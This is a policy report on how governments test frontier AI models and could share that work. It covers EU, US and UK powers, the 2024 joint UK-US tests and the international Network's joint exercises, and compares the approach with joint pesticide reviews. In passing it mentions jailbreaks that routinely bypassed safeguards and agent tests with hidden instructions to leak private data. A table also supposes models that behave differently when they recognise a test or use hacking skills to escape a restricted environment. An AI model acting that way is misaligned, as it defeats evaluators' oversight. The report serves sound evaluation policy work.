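The Commission also has to consider how the US government might respond to a decision against an American company. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Researchers and campaigners have still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their appeal, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

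### United States

More than one US government body tests AI models, but none can require a developer to submit a model. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since it was the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

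On 2 June 2026 Trump moved the lead in reviewing frontier models to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

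The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

Days after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened a week earlier. The halt was partial or temporary, because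 CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, based on tests in July, is public.

The White House's framework for testing AI models is secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations, asked Trump to publish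 it.

*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. A foreign authority therefore cannot tell which models the US has tested under the framework, or against what threshold, unless the US government or the developer tells it.

The government has other ways to influence a release. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, although Forlini does not report an order. In September it informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US testers go before British ones. A voluntary test may therefore lead to a binding decision under a law unrelated to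 testing. Developers have to consider that possibility when they decide whether to cooperate, and no published rule specifies which test results would lead to export controls.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of control:

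1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any attempt by the model to enter outside systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

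Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the government's earlier plan in the June order to examine models itself with its endorsement of "self-policing" by the companies in the accord. The accord did not cancel the order, so the two can operate together.

The outside auditors could eventually produce evidence that authorities share, but the accord does little to make that evidence comparable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The six companies could therefore hire six different auditors, each with its own methods. The auditors will examine whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower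 question than whether its model is dangerous. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not give the state a right to test models.

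### United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a British government department, has experience testing frontier models but little legal power. It describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It can test unreleased models when developers agree, but it cannot demand documents, fine a company or block a release. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first, the institute had no legal power to require it. The British government promised legislation on the most powerful models in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

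*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that companies should have to show that their models are safe, whereas this approach lets them go ahead until somebody else shows that a model is dangerous. Drug regulation supports this objection, since a company must prove its case before it sells a medicine. EU rules only partly answer the objection, because developers must assess and reduce risks themselves but the Commission still has to find grounds before it can restrict a model. Requiring proof of safety would be difficult in practice, though, because AISI thinks that evaluations cannot yet provide it. A government that adopted such a rule today would have to block every frontier model or accept weaker evidence than the rule seems to demand.

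### Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia

At the start of 2026, South Korea had the firmest law of the five. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The largest fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

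Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate but face no penalties if they refuse. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, which left the Canadian AI Safety Institute as a research and advisory body. Singapore has an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, and voluntary government guidelines. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and, a few weeks later, chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the compulsory safeguards it had been considering.

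### The powers compared

| Authority | What it may demand | What it may decide | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: European Commission, through the AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model, including its weights | Require changes; restrict, withdraw or recall a model; impose fines | The AI Act |
| US: CAISI | Nothing | Nothing about a release | Voluntary agreements |
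| US: NSA and other security agencies | Nothing under the June order | Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | An unpublished voluntary framework |
| US: other parts of government | Depends on the law they use | Export controls, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Laws written for other purposes |
| UK: AISI | Nothing | Nothing about a release | Voluntary agreements |
| South Korea: science ministry | Results of the developer's own risk work | Orders to stop or correct a breach; small fines | The AI Basic Act |
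| Japan: national government | Cooperation with an investigation, without penalties | Guidance and advice | The AI Promotion Act |
| Canada, Singapore and Australia: safety institutes | Nothing | Nothing about a release | Voluntary agreements |

The White House Accord does not appear in the table because it gives no authority a role in testing. Its auditors work for the companies and report to their boards.

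### Why advisers can share more easily than regulators

An institute that only gives advice can divide its work with few legal complications. Suppose AISI leaves the biology tests of Heron, the imaginary model described earlier, to a partner institute that makes a mistake. British ministers would receive bad advice, which could matter a great deal, but the developer would have no ruling to challenge. The two institutes need to agree on methods, timing and confidentiality, and can otherwise share as much as they like. Medicines regulators value a separate decision for each country above any other protection, but it is irrelevant to the two institutes because neither institute makes such decisions.

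Before the European Commission can fine a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under the Commission's procedural rules, the company can ask for every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions. They cannot see internal papers of the Commission or other authorities unless the Commission needs those papers to prove an infringement.

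Suppose that AISI gets past Heron's safeguards in eleven hours and sends the AI Office a two-page summary. The developer's experts would ask which version of the model AISI tested, how skilled the testers were, and whether the method worked a second time. The Commission could not answer from the summary. It would need the full record and staff who understood it well enough to defend the conclusion.

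The Commission may require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU's rules has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". AISI's report on Heron could lead the Commission to ask questions under Article 91 or start an Article 92 evaluation, but it could not replace that evaluation. The Commission might appoint a foreign institute's specialists as its independent experts, but it would have to consider any contracts between them and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators that receive early access often have agreements with the companies they test.

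A regulator can still share work if its partners let it examine the evidence behind their conclusions, as second readers in the Access Consortium can. This saves less work than accepting the conclusions unchecked, because the partners have to hand over complete records and the regulator has to check them. It would still be much less work than designing and running every test alone.

The NSA is also a difficult partner, in its case because of secrecy. The June order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. A European authority could hardly defend a decision by citing a classified American score that it was not allowed to show the developer.

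### Do developers change anything after an outside evaluation?

Most authorities cannot force developers to act on serious findings, which would matter less if developers always did so anyway. The best available count is in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. It draws 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

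The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and, for 154 of them (86%), found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding.

The 86% figure can include warnings that developers acted on, because the definition of a response is strict. A case counts as having no response if AISI finds a weakness in an unreleased model and the developer quietly repairs it, or if the developer announces better safeguards without mentioning AISI. Quiet repairs may be common, since early access lets developers fix problems before release. But outsiders, including a foreign authority that reads only the published report, cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair.

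Governments also did little with the findings. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, as in the regulation of food, drugs and transport. The Access Consortium's merged list of questions already does part of this for medicines. AISI and CAISI could also send a developer a joint list, but they could not withhold approval until it replied. The Commission is better able to insist on an answer, although its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, the last month the study covers.

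## How far have governments shared the testing of AI models?

Since 2024, governments have tested unreleased AI models side by side and run joint exercises, mostly on models that anyone could download. None of these projects divided a review between authorities as the Access Consortium does. The closest was a 2025 cyberattack exercise in which several institutes split up the test runs and the analysis, but they were studying test methods, and no government had a decision to make about the models.

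### British and American tests in 2024

The British and American AI safety institutes, now AISI and CAISI, signed an agreement that covered joint testing of advanced models, shared research, shared access to models and transfers of staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Cooperation was more limited in an early case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The British institute tested a near-final version of the model and shared the results with the American one, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

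In autumn 2024 the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and also tested its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published them on 19 November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a report from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in the same subjects except safeguards. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December.

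US AISI and UK AISI both worked on every subject. Each chose its own tasks, ran them separately and wrote up its own results, but they discussed methods and what the findings meant. Their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes a common procedure. Staff first tried the model on a small set of practice tasks and read the results to find faults in the set-up that might lower its performance. They corrected those faults before running the full tests.

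The table gives the published results. Figures in brackets are for the best of the comparison models, which were already available.

| Subject | Institute and test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyberattack | UK: "apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46%, depending on the document (46%) |
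| AI development | US: public tasks in improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK: private tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK: private tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology | US: public multiple-choice questions | Similar to the comparison models | Similar to the best comparison models |
| Biology | UK | Not published | Not published |
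| Safeguards | US: public jailbreaks | Bypassed in most cases | Not tested |
| Safeguards | UK: public and private jailbreaks | Routinely bypassed | Not tested |

The institutes therefore ran their tests side by side instead of dividing the subjects between them. The overlap was informative because their cyberattack tests ranked the models differently. The American institute found Claude slightly worse than the best comparison model and o1 clearly better. The British institute found Claude better than the best comparison model and o1 no better. Two governments that each read only one institute's results could have disagreed about which release was the bigger advance.

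The institutes' results may have differed without either making a mistake, because they used different tasks and some of the gaps are tiny. On 40 challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge. But because the tasks differed, neither institute's results could be used to confirm the other's. To do that, one institute would have had to rerun some of the other's tasks or review the other's records.

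Scores also changed between the two reports, even for the same models. Claude scored 57% on the American AI-development tasks in November, but in December none of the comparison models, including Claude, scored above 49%. On the British cyberattack tasks, the best score among the same four models rose from 36% to 46%. NIST does not explain either change. The institutes had adapted their agents, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, to suit o1. The later report also lists Amazon as Claude's host, while the earlier one lists Anthropic. An authority that wants to know whether a new model is more capable may therefore have to retest the old one too.

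The same set of runs can also produce more than one figure. Given ten attempts at each of the 40 American challenges, o1 solved 45% of them at least once, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The British cyberattack row has two figures for o1, 36% from NIST's summary and 46% from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The higher figure would put o1 level with the best comparison model instead of behind it.

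Other governments could make only limited use of these results. The British institute withheld its biology findings for both models, so outsiders had only the American ones. The o1 tests also used an early version of the model that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

Both technical reports warn that the results do not show whether a model is safe or suitable for release. The institutes shared tests and published the results, but they did not jointly assess the risk. In 2026 they went further, publishing a page on Kimi K3 with joint conclusions about what that model could do to a real company's systems.

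Specialists from two other US agencies, the NSA and CISA, helped the American institute by reading the records of o1's cyberattack attempts and commenting on the model's strengths and on how hard and realistic the tasks were. This resembles the Access Consortium's second reading, except that all the readers worked for one country.

### The Network's three joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has run three joint exercises to compare testing methods. The participants did not review a developer's submission, and they had no release date to meet or list of questions to send to a company.

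| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tests | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: pilot | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests; other members advised | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025: languages | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts; ten languages including English | Singapore and Japan |
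| February 2025: cyberattack | UK ran the tests; France, Japan and South Korea supplied tasks or translations; others helped with analysis | Mistral Large | 40 hacking challenges and 13,000 French prompts, ten attempts each | UK |
| July 2025: fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges | About 1,500 tasks across nine languages | Singapore |
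| July 2025: cyberattack | UK, EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with analysis | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | UK |

The pilot showed that laboratories can easily get different results from the same test. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics test, showed it eight worked examples and told it to reason in steps. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Llama scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

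The institutes shared their code and records to find out why. The causes were differences in how the software picked out the model's final answer and in how much text the model was allowed to write. Correcting for these raised Singapore's score to 96.2% and cut the model's measured error rate from about 10% to about 4%.

In the reading test, the institutes used different prompts on purpose. The American institute spent more time improving its prompts, gave detailed instructions and asked Llama to reason before answering. It recorded a score of 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The difference came from elicitation, so this time there was no fault to correct. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. Authorities that want to use each other's scores therefore have to agree on how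 much effort to put into elicitation, as well as on which test to run.

The Network applied part of this lesson in its second exercise. For the cyberattack tests, members agreed on prompts at the start and used the same software, Britain's Inspect, to run the tests and read the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time when members compared interpretations.

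The language tests drew on skills that no single institute had. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and institutes with fluent speakers then judged the answers. In these tests, the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Human reviewers caught mistakes by the AI model that graded the answers, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the model hosted differently, to see whether hosting affected the results. The main findings rest on one run per language and, for most languages, only a few reviewers.

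The members had unequal control over that work. Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. Because the models were open and the Network published the prompts, Kenya could in principle repeat the work later if it had the computing power.

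The third exercise tested agents, which are harder to judge than chatbots because the evaluator has to follow a series of actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as retrieving another person's chat history or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The better agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it.

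Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while France and South Korea tried other models and settings. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgments of the English results. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. An authority that accepted a partner's automated scores without checking a sample could miss some failures.

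The cyberattack tests of July 2025 came closest to sharing the work. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed to start with ten attempts at each challenge, the same limit on the text the model could process, and the same "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Each institute then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined the analysis, which the institutes divided among themselves.

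The analysis found faults in the tests that anyone who saw only the success rates would have blamed on the models. In one set of challenges, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One challenge gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required an online file that testers could open in a browser but the models could not reach, and both failed every time. Seah and colleagues think more capable models could probably have worked around many of these problems, so a fault in the set-up may affect some models more than others.

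Two published accounts of this exercise disagree on which model was sensitive to temperature. UK AISI says in its summary that Model F became less accurate as temperature rose, while Model E barely changed. Seah and colleagues say the opposite in the full report, and their detailed figures support them, so an authority that relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model. On one set of challenges, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

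The United States took part in the first two exercises but is not listed as a participant in the third, although the institutes used CAISI's version of one set of hacking challenges.

### The dispute over access in 2026

The exercises of 2024 and 2025 mostly used open models, which the institutes could test without a developer's permission. They needed permission to test the most capable closed models, and in 2026 the US government began to influence which foreign authorities received it.

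US officials imposed the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after discovering a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. The ban covered all foreign nationals, including employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks. The European Commission responded that security was a common problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic called the flaw narrow. To end the restrictions, the company strengthened the safeguards and offered the US government more early access.

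On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of vetted American organisations. AISI was not among them, the first time Anthropic had excluded it from testing a model before release. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, pointed out that it had not lost access to American models in general, citing the test of GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express reports that he also wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

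The Financial Times' sources said that British national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer see the most advanced models. Other officials were concerned that British companies would fall behind if they could not use these models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) also reports concern within AISI itself. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

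On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US testers go first. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

According to Mint, a senior US official said the White House wanted to examine the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that description only if US authorities had seen the model first.

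The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software could reveal flaws in American systems, and the US government may want time to repair them before more people have the model. But if the US goes first and takes most of the period before release, AISI has to hurry or test a product that is already on sale. In Project Orbis, the equivalent would be moving from a Type A review, done together with the FDA, to a Type C review, done after the FDA's. Letting the US go first would also prevent a joint test like the one the two institutes ran in 2024, when both had access before release.

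The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times. The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies in the reported White House request, so its cooperation does not show that the request had ended. His statement also did not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

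The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access to an older model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, after the EU lobbied for it. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and extent of that access. The American export controls complicated the talks, and foreign institutions remained uncertain about access even after Washington relaxed the controls.

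The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after the first offer. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. AISI, by comparison, had been among the first organisations outside the US to test the original Mythos. The Commission had gained the legal power to demand access for its AI Office only a few weeks earlier, and its spokesman attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

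Given delays like these, authorities that divided a review would need to have a substitute for each partner or agree not to begin until every participating authority has access.

### Britain's agreement with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's statement, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of cooperation between the governments and their AI institutes:

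- **Standards:** they will work on compatible standards that help each country recognise sound AI security practices, and choose priorities for common international standards.
- **Information:** they will improve how they share information, including through Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.
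- **Technical work:** they will hold regular exchanges about frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The institutes promise regular technical exchanges, but they promise only to "explore" coordinated evaluations. That wording does not oblige either institute to test a model, give the other access to it or use the other's findings. The announcement also omits how they would choose models, divide subjects or settle disagreements. The two countries could discuss sensitive findings through Five Eyes channels, but several members of the Network, including Japan, Singapore and the EU, are outside that group.

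The older British agreement with the United States was more ambitious, since it included joint testing and shared access to models, but the White House still asked American developers to keep new models from AISI. Britain and Canada would face the same problem with an unreleased American model, because they would need the developer's consent and might also need the US government's. They could begin with models whose weights are public, which Canada could test in French as well as English.

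## How could the assessment be split?

Authorities could divide the assessment of frontier models by risk area or by stage of the work, assign each part a lead reviewer and second readers, or each assess different models. Each arrangement uses some expertise well, but under most of them one authority's finding can change what another's results mean. Pesticide regulators have dealt with a similar problem since they began dividing reviews by scientific discipline in the 1990s, and they have estimated how much work this saves.

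### Four ways to divide the work

The assessment could be divided by risk area, with one authority taking cyberattack, another biology and a third loss of control, which is the risk that a model acts in ways people do not intend and cannot stop. The authorities that examined Heron, the imaginary model described earlier, divided the work roughly this way. The areas need different specialists and equipment. A virologist cannot judge a test run on a simulated company network, and an authority that has built such a network can reuse it for the next model.

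The drawback is that all the teams are testing the same model, often with the same software. If Authority A discovers that its software cut off Heron's answers too early, and Authority B used the same software, B's reassuring result in biology is doubtful too. Other findings also matter outside the area where a team makes them:

| What one team finds | Results it affects |
|---|---|
| The testing software cut off the model's answers | Every capability score from teams that used the same software, since all may be too low |
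| The model refuses dangerous tasks during capability tests | Cyberattack and biology scores, which may reflect refusals instead of abilities |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | All results, including those on safeguards |
| The model can break into computer networks | Loss of control, since the model might use the same skill to get out of a restricted environment |
| Testers can bypass the safeguards quickly | The seriousness of any dangerous ability that another team has found |

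In a medicine review, the agencies can refer an occasional impurity from the chemists to the toxicologists. Questions that involve more than one team would come up for nearly every AI model, so the teams would need to share findings early enough to repeat a test.

Authorities could instead divide the work by stage. One would design the tests, another elicit the model's abilities, a third score the output and a fourth interpret the scores. This suits institutes with one unusual strength, such as engineers who are good at building agents, fluent speakers of a language, or analysts who know what criminals are trying to do. But each stage has to wait for the one before it, so the division saves little calendar time. The authority that interprets the scores also has to trust tests it did not design or run.

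When the assessment is divided by stage, a mistake in elicitation is especially serious because one team prepares the model for every risk area. Suppose each elicitation team has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake (an invented figure). If one team serves four risk areas, there is a 10% chance that all four results are wrong. If each area has its own team and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one wrong result rises to 34%, but the chance that all four are wrong falls to one in 10,000. The average number of wrong results is the same in both cases. The single team's mistake is harder to notice because four wrong results can appear to support each other. However, one good check of that team's work would protect all four areas.

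With lead reviewers and second readers, every authority sees every part of the assessment. The Access Consortium combines this method with a division by module, and AI authorities could combine it with a division by risk area. A small authority with one or two specialists can contribute as a second reader, since questioning an assessment takes fewer people than producing one. However, the second reader depends on the lead's records. A transcript may show that a hacking challenge gave the wrong file name, but the second reader needs access to the model to find out what Heron could have done with better tools.

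Finally, each authority could review different models. A single team would see how Heron's cyber skills, safeguards and behaviour interact, and the authorities would have little to coordinate. However, each would still need specialists in every risk area, so they would not pool the scarcest expertise. Their scores would also be hard to compare, as the British and American institutes found in 2024 when their cyberattack tests ranked the same models differently. If each authority reviewed its own country's developers, the US would review most frontier models, and governments would be judging companies they want to succeed.

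For a frontier model, it is probably best to divide the review by risk area, with second readers for each area and a separate check of elicitation. Dividing by model makes more sense for less capable models that most authorities would otherwise not have time to test.

### How pesticide regulators divide a review

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries needs approval in each. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agrees common formats and test methods for chemicals. In the joint reviews described in its *Guidance Document on the Planning and Implementation of Joint Reviews of Pesticides*, primary reviewers evaluate each scientific discipline and the other authorities check their work.

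The steps resemble those of the Access Consortium, and the authorities send the company one joint letter if the data are inadequate. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, each authority then does its own risk assessment before it decides.

Pesticide regulators therefore stop sharing earlier than the authorities in the Heron example, who agreed on a common assessment. At a workshop reported by OECD (2002), the pesticide industry's federation argued that regulators should share only the evaluation of individual studies and a list of the critical results. It wanted risk assessments to stay national because farming methods, climate and diet differ between countries. By the same reasoning, AI authorities could agree on what Heron did and how reliable the tests were, and each could then work out what that means for its own hospitals and power companies.

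The Western Producer's *Joint reviews of pesticides encounter roadblocks* (2016) gives an example in which the US EPA reviews the environmental data and Canada's regulator reviews toxicology. The two regulators do not always reach the same decision. The Government of Canada's *Joint Reviews* (2009) records that in May 2001 the US approved thiamethoxam, an insecticide, for spraying on certain fruit and vegetables, while Canada decided against that use.

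The best-known estimate of savings comes from a study of joint pesticide reviews presented to an OECD working group in 2007. According to EPA's *The Value of Countries Working Together to Regulate Pesticides* (2009), the study found that a joint review by three to five countries takes 33% to 40% fewer resources than separate reviews. The savings on expert work far exceeded the extra cost of management, coordination and travel. EPA also estimated that it saved $1.4 million in outside spending over seven joint reviews, or about $200,000 each.

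A later survey supports that range. In OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, government experts estimated that a full pesticide review takes 1.95 person-years and that having another country's report saves 1.02 of them, or 52%. Three countries would then need the work of about two full reviews instead of three, a saving of 35% before accounting for coordination. These are officials' estimates, and nobody timed matched reviews to check them. The saving per review also depends on the product. OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry* puts it at 35% for industrial chemicals, compared with 52% for pesticides.

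In pesticide regulation, sharing test data saves much more than sharing reviews. The OECD estimates that companies save about €207 million a year because countries accept the same test data, while governments save only €2.2 million by using each other's review reports. Companies pay for the tests, which cost an average of €21.5 million for each new pesticide. AI authorities run many of their own tests, so they could gain more by accepting a partner's test results than by sharing the work of assessing them, but they would give up an independent test.

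There is less evidence on speed. The first OECD-wide joint review, which seven countries completed in 2008, took 15 months instead of the usual 21 to 24, according to The Western Producer. But that review covered only one product, and regulators may have given it extra attention because it was the first.

Joint review became routine in North America. The NAFTA Technical Working Group on Pesticides' *Accomplishments Report for the period of 2008-2013* counts 20 new pesticides that at least two of the three countries registered through joint or shared reviews. But by 2016 European countries had withdrawn from global joint reviews. Pierre Petelle of the industry association CropLife Canada told The Western Producer that other countries found it hard to match American and Canadian expertise and that the highly regimented process had scared some away. Regulators were considering partial joint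 reviews, in which a country could help set limits on pesticide residues in food without joining the rest of the review. An AI authority whose only strong team is in biology could similarly join just the biology part of a review.

European countries still share work among themselves. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance Document on Work-Sharing in the Northern Zone*, which covers one region of the EU, is in its fourteenth version and is 165 pages long, which suggests that the participants have to agree on a lot.

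### A worked example of costs and missed flaws

All the figures in this example are invented. Three authorities want to assess Heron in four risk areas. A full review of one area takes 30 reviewer-days, where a reviewer-day is one person's work for one day. If every authority reviews all four areas, the total is 3 × 4 × 30 = 360 reviewer-days.

If the three authorities divide the work, each of the four areas has one lead reviewer, which takes 4 × 30 = 120 days. The other two authorities are second readers and spend a quarter as long, or 7.5 days each per area, which adds 4 × 2 × 7.5 = 60 days. With 20 days for coordination, the total is 200 days, 44% less than if they didn't divide the work.

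That saving is a little larger than the pesticide experts estimated, and the example may allow too little time for second readers. The experts thought that a country with another country's report would still need 48% of the original effort. If second readers of AI evidence needed that much, the total would rise to 255 days and the saving would fall to 29%.

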